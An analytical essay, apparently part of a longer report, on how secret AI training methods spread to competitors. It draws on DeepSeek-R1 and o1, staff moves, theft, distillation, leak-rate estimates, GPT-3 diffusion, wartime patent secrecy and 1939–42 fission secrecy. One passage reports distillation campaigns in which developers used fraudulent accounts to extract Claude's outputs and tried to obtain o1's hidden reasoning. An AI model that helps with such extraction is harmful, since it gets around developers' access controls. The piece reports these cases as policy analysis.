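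Other groups rebuilt DeepSeek's small models by training on R1's answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) compares several of these projects. One of them, Light-R1, scored 73 percent on the AIME, slightly above DeepSeek's own 72.6 percent. Only two of the projects' reports, including Light-R1's, mention properly removing test questions from the training data, so some of the other projects' scores may be too high.

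### What the dates can and cannot show

Followers took 132 days after the announcement and 54 days after the paper, but this doesn't show that the paper was about two and a half times as helpful, because the two tasks were very different. DeepSeek matched the leader's best public model with a 671-billion-parameter model, while the DAPO team repeated a side experiment on a model about a twentieth of that size.

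DeepSeek had also been publishing work on reinforcement learning for reasoning since 2023, well before OpenAI's announcement in September, and the training algorithm in the R1 paper comes from one of its own 2024 papers. R1 might have appeared in January even if OpenAI had announced nothing. DeepSeek does credit o1 as the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought, so the announcement probably had some influence, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

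DeepSeek may also have trained R1 partly on o1's answers. The company says it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from official reports. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought, which would have made copying harder. But the R1 paper says the team tried prompting unnamed "models" for detailed answers to use as starting examples. DeepSeek hasn't released its training data, so outsiders can't check.

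The dates show that withholding the method gave OpenAI a public lead of only about four months over its fastest follower. That seems ordinary, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as catching up with closed ones "in only a few months". The R1 paper probably mattered more to developers who, unlike DeepSeek, had no such research of their own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's pipeline the de facto reference implementation for using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

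### Openness about methods, capabilities, safety and plans

DeepSeek disclosed much more than OpenAI about how it trained its model but less about how safe it was, so neither company can be called simply "open" or "closed". OpenAI published a table of safety test results. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. DeepSeek described a stage of training for harmlessness, but its main results table covers only English, Chinese, programming and mathematics.

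Bostrom distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but he is less sure about source code. He worries that technical openness tightens competition, and in slides from January 2017 he observed that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the others. Krakovna similarly distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards.

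Four kinds of disclosure matter most in the dispute over publishing. Publishing methods shows other developers how to build a system. Publishing the system's level of capability shows them that it can be built, but also warns governments and the public. Safety findings can help other developers avoid accidents, and plans let outsiders object before a company acts on them. In his essay, Bensinger opposes publishing capabilities research of any kind but praises OpenAI for publishing its plans, because researchers can spot a bad plan and argue against it. He thinks this happened with OpenAI's original plan.

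A laboratory can't always separate the four. OpenAI wrote that it had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them in the chain of thought, and that this made the model harder to trick. This is a safety finding, but competitors also learn something from it about how to train such a model. Krakovna suggested a finer division, in which a developer would release the code for a system's objective but keep the code that optimises it private, so that the public could check what the system was for. For R1, this would have revealed much of the method, because the rewards are the objective, and the fact that simple right-or-wrong rewards were enough was one of the main things followers wanted to know.

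Krakovna also pointed out that outsiders can hardly verify how much technical information a company shares. An announcement may look detailed but leave out the most important information.

### Scores without methods, weights without recipes, papers without settings

A benchmark score can reveal little more than a rumour would, or nearly as much as a sketch of the method, depending on what is published with it. If OpenAI had published only that o1 solved 74 percent of the AIME, competitors would have learned that such a score was possible but not how to reach it, and they might have doubted the number. To make a score credible, a laboratory has to explain how it ran the test, and the explanation can reveal part of the method. OpenAI reported 74 percent with one answer per problem, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000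 answers. Competitors could see from these figures that sampling many answers helps, and that choosing well among them helps further.

Weights released without a training recipe are harder to classify, and even informed writers disagree about R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as fully open-source. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, And other SoTA* (2025) calls it only open-weight, because DeepSeek kept back its training data and fine-tuning code. The weights are enough for a developer that wants to use the model or copy its abilities into a smaller one, as Light-R1 showed, but a developer that wants to build something better than R1 gets more from the recipe. The last step in the table is therefore the most valuable to a group with few chips, but perhaps not to a large competitor. The fear of unaligned AGI applies to releasing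 either weights or recipes, since a follower could be dangerous by running a finished AGI or by learning to build its own.

A paper can also omit the settings that make its method work. DeepSeek's formula contains one setting that limits how far each update can change the model and another that keeps the model near its starting point. The first version of the paper doesn't give a value for either. When the DAPO team first tried the algorithm, they got 30 percent on the AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, because other groups were having the same trouble.

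They closed the gap with five changes. One loosened the limit on updates. At the limit's usual value of 0.2, a word's probability can rise only from 1 percent to 1.2 percent in one update, so the model rarely explores unusual steps. The largest gain, from 42 to 50 percent, came from discarding questions for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong. All the answers to such a question get the same reward, so *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from them. No single omission explains the shortfall, and the team's success doesn't show that DeepSeek made the same changes.

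The DAPO team then released their code, their settings and 17,000 training problems. An expanded version of DeepSeek's paper later described its training problems by type, including 26,000 in mathematics. By leaving out its settings, DeepSeek had delayed a well-staffed competitor by less than two months. Once that competitor published, everyone else could start from 50 percent instead of 30.

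## How private results reach other developers

A laboratory that publishes nothing can expect to keep a result private for longer than DeepSeek kept its settings, but probably not forever. Each month there is some chance that a given follower learns the result, and precautions lower that chance but don't eliminate it.

In an invented example, a follower's monthly chance of learning a training method is 3 percent through staff who move, 2 percent through conversation, 0.5 percent through theft and 4 percent through studying the leader's product. These add up to a rate of about 9.5 percent a month. If the rate stays constant, the follower waits 1/0.095 months on average, or about ten and a half. Ending theft would add less than three weeks to that wait, while halving the chance of learning the method from the product would add almost three months.

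Real rates change over time. They rise as more people inside the laboratory learn the method, and after the first leak the second developer can leak it too. The number of followers also matters. If there are five, the first of them will probably have the method long before the average follower does, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause the disaster that Soares and Bensinger fear. (A follower can also find the method independently, which isn't a leak but ends the leader's advantage all the same.)

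### Staff and conversation

An engineer who changes employer can be more useful to a developer trying to catch up than a paper. She knows which settings made the method work and what her old colleagues tried and gave up on. In a comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 document about adequate AGI projects, a reader pointed out that even if a project keeps its research private and has excellent security, its researchers can quit and join a competitor or start their own project. In 2021, for example, Dario Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic. The group included several of the people behind OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing a computing budget.

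OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where courts refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. A Californian company can still make its staff promise to keep its secrets, and can sue those who don't. But it has to identify the secret and show that somebody took it, used it or threatened to, and it can't claim a person's general skill as its own. California's courts have also rejected the argument that a new job would inevitably lead someone to use a former employer's secrets.

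In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI employees to get trade secrets about xAI's Grok models and data centres. OpenAI called the suit harassment and said it had no interest in other laboratories' secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint because it didn't describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a new version. Such lawsuits usually depend on evidence that files were copied. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed leaves no such evidence, so court records probably miss most of the knowledge that staff take to a new employer.

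Conversation usually reveals less than a new employee does, perhaps only a hint that some line of research is going well. For example, in November 2023, almost ten months before OpenAI announced o1, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that the company had a project called Q* that could solve some school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new code name, Strawberry, and aimed at better reasoning. OpenAI gave no details in reply to either report. Competitors who read the news had a rumour to act on long before they had a benchmark score, so they had more warning than the 132 days between o1's announcement and DeepSeek's paper.

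### Theft

A thief, who may be an employee, can take anything a company stores, including documents, code and the weights of a finished model. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The files concerned the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Ding pleaded not guilty, but in January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files would have been more useful to another developer for building and running large computers than for improving its training methods.

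Better security sometimes lowers the risk of theft by less than one would expect. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western developers merged their AGI work into one project. The model weights would probably be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But the project would also be a more valuable target, which might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. The research note concludes that nobody can say which effect would be larger. Something similar is likely to hold for a single private result, since a method valuable enough to keep secret is also valuable to thieves.

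Security also affects who obtains leaked results. Forethought expects that a merged project would do more to keep weights from spreading widely than to keep them from China, which has the resources and a strong motive to steal them. A published paper is available to careless small developers and powerful governments at the same time, whereas a well-guarded secret, if stolen, is more likely to go to a powerful government. Whether that is safer depends on which of these two groups is more likely to build unaligned AGI.

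### Distillation and the released product

Besides getting inside information from stolen files and former employees, a follower can study a released product from outside. It can find out what the model does well, and it can train its own model on the released model's answers, which is called distillation. The new model learns to produce similar answers, so a capability can spread this way even though the follower doesn't learn how the original developer achieved it.

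Distillation can work better than using the method directly, as DeepSeek found with its small models. But a developer that is catching up needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Developers use it to put selected skills into smaller models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies that are short of chips because once an American model has answered a hard question, a Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it.

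In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed public accusation by a company, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and of using those exchanges to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies targeted Claude's best skills, such as coding and using software tools. It also accused DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers, which would provide rewards for reinforcement learning as well as examples to imitate.

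DeepSeek's share is less than 1 percent of the total, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek made its own small reasoning models with about 800,000 training examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could have been useful, though they could hardly have been the main source of a large model's general knowledge.

Distillation can start very soon after a product comes out. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A laboratory can prevent this completely only by keeping the model from customers, which costs much more than not publishing a paper. Hiding part of the output costs less. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, but other developers have tried to get around this. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship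 Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped one attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and that people connected with Moonshot were behind part of that attempt.

The accused companies said little at first. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN had asked all three for comment and that DeepSeek had not yet publicly answered a similar accusation from OpenAI. In June, Anthropic accused operators it linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, had no reply from Alibaba either. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

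The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Its spokesperson said that the United States had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, which it attributed to original changes in the model's architecture.

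In September the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published an advisory that named six Chinese companies and the American models each had allegedly targeted. China's foreign ministry rejected it as smears. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the ministry didn't address the allegations against particular companies, and that none of the companies was known to have responded to them either.

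Anthropic says it identified the three developers with high confidence from technical records of the accounts, in some cases with support from other companies, but the public can't inspect those records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports. Still, a general statement about China's self-reliance doesn't explain the accounts. Large-scale distillation seems likely to have taken place, but how much it contributed to any particular model is much less clear.

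Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. There is some evidence for this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in November 2026 that China's Z.AI, also called Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule with its next large model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That is only one source, but it is hard to see why the safeguards would delay a model that didn't depend on distillation at all.

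The safeguards have not stopped the practice. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, more than ten times its February figure. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the two counts cover different sets of companies.

Courts may be of little help against distillation, which is not in itself illegal. American laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The American advisory distinguishes getting around access controls from collecting text on the open web. The Next Web accepts the distinction but adds that American laboratories face a growing number of lawsuits over training material they didn't license.

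### Why ideas are harder to hold than weights

A laboratory has a better chance of stopping leaks of its models than of its ideas, because a large model's weights fill a very large file. Z.AI designed GLM-5.5 with roughly 3 trillion parameters, which would take up 3 terabytes at one byte each. If a laboratory let no more than one megabyte a second leave its computers, a thief would need 35 days to send out a copy, during which security staff could notice the transfer. An 8,000-word description of a training method takes up about 50 kilobytes and would get through in a twentieth of a second.

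A researcher can remember the description, so it doesn't need to go through the computers. DeepSeek's rule for comparing each answer with the rest of its group fits on one line. Code takes longer to memorise, but an experienced engineer who understands the method can often write it again.

Improvements in data are harder for researchers to take with them, because they can remember how their company filtered its text but not the text itself. If better data accounts for as much progress as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, then much of a leader's advantage is hard to leak. A follower that learned the filtering procedure would still have to collect the text and pay for the computation to process it.

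In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, published guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak under different rules. The guesses are part of a proposed agreement in which the United States and China would supervise each other's AI development. Under all three sets of rules below, the laboratories try to keep the model weights secret.

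| Regime | What may leave the research data centres | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and documentation, which anyone can read | about 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, and the researchers themselves | about 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research; researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with outsiders | about 14% |

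The authors call the figures very rough and say they are not security experts. They also give no period over which the leaks would happen. This is a serious omission for estimating how much time secrecy gains, because 47 percent within a month would be very different from 47 percent within five years.

The pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. Even with full transparency, the share of progress that gets out stays below 100 percent, since large parts of the training data and some settings would remain private. The authors expect algorithms to get out mainly through people, so filtering publications lowers the share by only 20 points if researchers can still go home. Keeping researchers on site lowers it more, by 33 points, but about a seventh of the progress still leaks.

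No AI company today works under rules like those of the third regime, and few researchers would accept them. The second is closer to how a secretive company already works, but it would admit Chinese and American government auditors, who might also leak ideas. So the 47 percent figure isn't a usable estimate of what leaks from OpenAI or Google now. The authors prefer full transparency, mainly because they expect it to improve public oversight. They think the strictest level of security for algorithms is extremely difficult to achieve, so their main protection against leaks is to limit how many new algorithms the laboratories develop.

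### How far behind open-weight models are

Another way to estimate the rate of leakage is to measure how quickly followers catch up. Many of the strongest followers release their weights, so analysts often compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at about three months for the period up to October 2025 and about four months since January 2026. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks.

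These figures suggest that private methods don't keep followers from reaching similar capabilities for long, but they don't measure how long a secret lasts, because a gap can also come from a difference in computation. Suppose a follower learns every method on the day the leader finds it but has only a third of the leader's computation. If both increase their computation fivefold a year, the follower reaches each level of effective compute about eight months after the leader, which is longer than any of the measured gaps.

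The gap can also be shorter than the time the leader's method stays secret, because a follower may reach the same score with a different method, published research or distillation, and never learn what the leader did. For example, some of DeepSeek's apparent catching up with o1 probably came from its own earlier research. The gap is also usually measured between public releases, so it understates the lead of a developer that used a model internally for months before selling it.

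An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it even harder to separate these causes. It restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost that computing power entirely. If this happens, the gap will widen even if American laboratories leak as much as before.

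Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, told VOA that measures against distillation and limits on computing power affect different stages of training. He expects the measures against distillation to have an effect sooner, because they interfere with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks after pre-training and produces the updates between major releases. Limits on computing power mainly affect the long pre-training runs that a new flagship model needs. A delayed update would therefore be better evidence about distillation than a delayed flagship, although both kinds of pressure seem to have hurt GLM-5.5.

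The gap between American and Chinese releases doesn't settle the argument over distillation either. China's Ministry of Commerce complained that American officials had ignored how short the gap was, which it presented as a sign of China's own ability. Anthropic attributes much of the same rapid progress to copying. A short gap leaves less time to copy a finished model, but copying is still possible if a developer can switch to a new model within a day of its release. Finding out how long a particular secret lasted would require knowing when a follower first learned the method and from whom, and companies have little reason to disclose that.

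## How much sooner others get a result because it was published

If a method will get out eventually, publishing it only saves followers time. Without the paper, a follower gets the method when it leaks or when the follower's own researchers find it, whichever comes first. With the paper, it has the method once its engineers have understood it and made it work on their own computers. The difference between the two dates is the counterfactual speed-up:

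speed-up = min(time to leak, time to rediscovery) − time to absorb the paper.

Suppose a follower would rediscover an unpublished method in nine months or get it through a leak in 12, but would need only one month to absorb a published paper. Publication then speeds the follower up by 9 − 1 = 8 months. If several groups are already close and rediscovery would take only two months, the speed-up is one month. Better security wouldn't help the leader in either case, because the follower would rediscover the method before it leaked.

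Nobody knows these times in advance, and this uncertainty shortens the expected wait for the first event, since either might come early. If 12 and nine months are averages, and each event has a constant chance of happening each month, the first comes after about five months on average. The expected speed-up is then about four months, half the figure above.

Publication also speeds up some followers more than others. A large laboratory working on the same problem may be weeks away from the answer. A small company with enough chips but few researchers might never find the method and be the last to hear of a leak, so publication could save it years. A leader that considers only its closest competitor will underestimate how much its paper helps everyone else.

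### Why the date of AGI moves less

Publishing one technique normally can't bring forward a follower's AGI by more than the speed-up. In the first example, the follower without the paper gets the method in month 9. By then it has everything it would have had in month 1 with the paper, plus eight months of other progress, so it can carry out the same plans at most eight months later.

The real difference is usually smaller because building AGI takes more than the method. If the follower also has to wait for a data centre that opens in month 20, it will have the method by then whether or not the leader publishes. Publication brings the follower's AGI forward only if the method is useful before the data centre opens, for instance by letting the follower run more experiments on its existing chips.

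The limit may not hold if a paper changes what people want to do. A famous result may persuade investors or governments to fund a whole field, which wouldn't happen if a follower quietly rediscovered the same technique. Something like this happened with both GPT-3 and nuclear fission.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Yudkowsky reports an objection from projects whose research is only nominally closed. It is a claim about how soon others would rediscover a result, and it holds only when another paper with the same result is very close to publication.

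There is some historical support for the idea that others would reach the same result independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once a society has the knowledge it depends on. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have a single author only because other researchers gave up when they saw the result in print. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest more.

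Such lists include only discoveries that people made more than once, so they can't show what share of all discoveries someone else would have made. They also give little information about how long the second discovery takes. Charles Darwin had kept natural selection largely to himself for about 20 years when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same theory in 1858. Even if someone else would eventually find an AI capabilities result, a 20-year delay would be extremely valuable to people who want more time for alignment research.

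Soares replies, according to Rob Bensinger, that even small delays add up. The total delay depends on whether the techniques build on one another. Delaying each of ten techniques by a month delays the last by ten months if each depends on the one before, but by only one month if developers can work on all ten at once.

Coordination between laboratories can also make a large difference, because a laboratory that rediscovers a result helps the others only if it publishes. In this invented example, a leader keeps a method private, and nine followers would each need 30 months on average to find it alone. The table gives the average time until a particular follower has the method, depending on how many of the other eight would keep it private if they found it. The last column also includes the possibility that the leader's method leaks to that follower, which would take 12 months on average.

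| Other followers that withhold | Average wait without leaks (months) | Average wait with leaks (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 8 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 of 8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 of 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 7 of 8 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 8 of 8 | 30 | 8.6 |

When one follower decides to withhold, it adds less than two weeks to the wait. The separate effects of eight such decisions sum to 3.3 months, but together the decisions add almost 27 months. If everyone is withholding and one laboratory starts to publish, the wait falls from 30 months to 15. With leaks, joint withholding adds only about six months, though that is still three times the sum of the separate effects.

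The example probably understates the effect in one respect, because it assumes that a follower always needs 30 months to find the method alone. Researchers build on each other's intermediate results, so if many laboratories withhold those too, each follower has more to work out and takes longer. How much longer is hard to guess, since a follower can sometimes reach the same capability by a different route.

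### How models like GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier tried to measure these delays for one generation of AI in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He examined nine language models, using public documents and exchanges with about 30 experts. OpenAI published the first, GPT-3, in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but didn't publish the paper for another year. The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B. It came 23 months after GPT-3 and did about 2 percent worse on average across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not yet succeeded.

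Computing power was the main obstacle for replicators. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and that Meta spent $1.7 million on the final run of its replication, mostly because newer chips did the work more cheaply. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the totals were about $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. The next obstacle was staff. He thinks a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of parameters. Most of the ideas were public, so they were not much of an obstacle.

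Publication may still have been important, because he ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped others up. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers for such a model, and he thinks they lacked only the insight that it would be so useful and that making it larger would bring predictable gains. An announcement with test results might have helped them almost as much as the full paper.

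Smaller developers had more use for the details. Cottier estimates how much time particular disclosures saved, or would have saved, two of them:

| What developers shared or withheld | Developer | Effect on its project | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3's training settings, published | EleutherAI | 1 month saved | 0 to 3 months |
| Training code, mostly not public | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
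| Training code, mostly not public | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, mostly not public | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

His estimate of the time to rediscovery is the most relevant number for the speed-up formula. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the scaling rule behind it, he thinks another developer would have discovered one or the other after about six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. DeepMind could act on the insight at once, so publication may have saved it about six months. It may have saved Meta much less, because if another developer had found and published the same result in November 2020, Meta would still have had 17 months before it released OPT-175B. But if that developer had kept the result private, Meta could have waited much longer for it.

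Cottier also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

He warns that he generalised from a few cases and that many of his figures could be several times too high or too low. The six months in particular is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The study is also dated. Every developer he examined had published its model's design and training settings, so the cases show how AI spreads when developers are fairly open, and today's leading laboratories disclose less. Followers have also become more capable, as DeepSeek showed when it matched o1 without a paper to copy.

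### Wartime patents

A much larger set of withheld results comes from the Second World War. From 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm the war effort. It issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on about one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An applicant who received one could not disclose the invention, patent it or appeal the order. In November 1945 the government lifted almost all the orders at once. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied their effects.

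Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, and examined how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from early 1945 for less than one. Looking only at the overall difference would be misleading, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations in later patents as typical ones from the same field and year.

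Across all inventors, he found no clear effect of longer secrecy on whether a later patent cited the invention. He did find one among inventors without government research contracts, whose secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940, after the adjustment for ordinary patents. Government contractors' patents showed no such difference, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and others who needed them.

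The effect was temporary. Inventions kept secret only briefly were more likely to be cited in patents filed three or four years later, but the difference faded after that. Gross calls the missing patents a lost generation. Secrecy seems to have delayed work building on these inventions, and other inventors returned to them once the orders ended.

The orders also seem to have kept the information from the public. Gross searched other patents and millions of digitised books for technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Use of these words jumped only in 1945, when the government began to lift the orders in large numbers.

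These results support the idea that withheld research slows other people's research, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. The main effect appears in only one group of inventors. The Patent Office didn't print citations before 1947, so Gross couldn't use them to follow what inventors did during most of the period of secrecy. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were similar, not that one inventor learned from the other. We can't tell from the study how often a competitor rediscovered a secret invention.

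Besides hiding information, a secrecy order took away the patent and could stop the inventor from selling anything that would reveal the invention. Gross found almost no new terms from secret patents in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. Some later research may not have been done because nobody could make money from the invention. An AI laboratory that keeps its training method private can still use it, sell the resulting model and build on the method in its own research. Other developers can learn from that model, whereas Du Pont's competitors had no product to study. AI companies also can't threaten former employees with the two years in prison that people faced for breaking a secrecy order.

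### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The closest precedent for Soares and Bensinger's proposal is an attempt by physicists to stop publishing on uranium. In December 1938, researchers in Germany found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to split other nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, which might power a reactor or a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews.

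Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to keep their results unpublished, and promised to send a telegram if they agreed on anything. No telegram came for weeks, so Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Two groups at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, independently found the same thing that month.

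Szilard and his friends then proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, so that nobody need fear losing credit. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr despite his doubts, but Joliot refused in April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would respect the agreement. He also feared losing research funding if competitors published first, and he had read an American news release that wrongly suggested others had already announced his result.

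Researchers in a competitive field who argue that other people will publish anyway can easily overestimate how many competitors they have. Joliot's team believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question, but according to Weart, only the Columbia physicists were doing a similar experiment. Fermi, who also opposed secrecy, had made the same assumption as Joliot's team. Researchers who make this mistake will underestimate how much time their publication saves others.

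On 22 April the French published an estimate that each split releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, three scientists sent the authorities two separate letters. Official research followed in both countries. The French paper thus persuaded governments to fund the whole subject, as well as speeding up one measurement.

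Secrecy can also be useless because others soon find the same result. Between June 1939 and February 1940, scientists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately worked out that a reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. None of them published the finding. Szilard finished his paper on it in February 1940 and withheld it, but Werner Heisenberg had already described similar findings in a secret report to the German army in December 1939.

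Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement of carbon in spring 1940 is the best candidate for a secret that mattered. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work as a moderator. Fermi was angry when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he kept the number private at the request of George Pegram, a senior colleague. In January 1941, Walther Bothe in Germany measured much higher absorption. The Germans gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

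Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the traditional view that a mistake by Bothe misled Germany. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data, using millibarns, a unit of how strongly a nucleus absorbs neutrons:

| Material | Absorption as measured (millibarns) | Corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, corrected (parts per million of boron or equivalent) |
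| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bothe's Siemens graphite, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Purest American graphite, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | – |

Bothe's graphite did absorb too many neutrons, because it contained too much boron. He wrongly blamed the carbon, but Park and colleagues conclude that he was right to reject the graphite that Germany could make. The Americans succeeded because they got an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, from an oil company in Pennsylvania. The leading German manufacturer had lost its American supply in January 1940, and the German steel industry was already short of coke.

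Fermi's number would also have surprised German physicists less than Weart's account implies. Heisenberg had predicted almost exactly the same value, 3 millibarns, in his report. Park and colleagues think Fermi's 1940 value resulted from experimental errors, and physicists in Chicago got 4.9 millibarns when they repeated the measurement in 1942. By April 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron in Bothe's graphite. An army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but called purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

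If this account is right, the Germans might have learned from publication about a year earlier that the problem was impurity, but they would still have lacked the coke, so they would perhaps have built a reactor no sooner. A number from Fermi might still have led them to look harder for pure graphite in 1940, but the evidence about materials makes it hard to credit this secret with stopping a German reactor. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, similarly cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that secrecy kept it ignorant of the American project.

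Secrecy may also have misled friendly scientists. The French team had chosen heavy water too. Some of its members brought that preference to Britain after the fall of France, and British physicists adopted their view that carbon was unpromising.

American physicists finally brought the publication of fission research under control in summer 1940. That May, Szilard had persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. But in June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which decided what to print without government involvement. As the invented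 table would suggest, one open laboratory had been enough to spoil the 1939 attempt at secrecy, and the control became effective once nearly everyone in the country joined.

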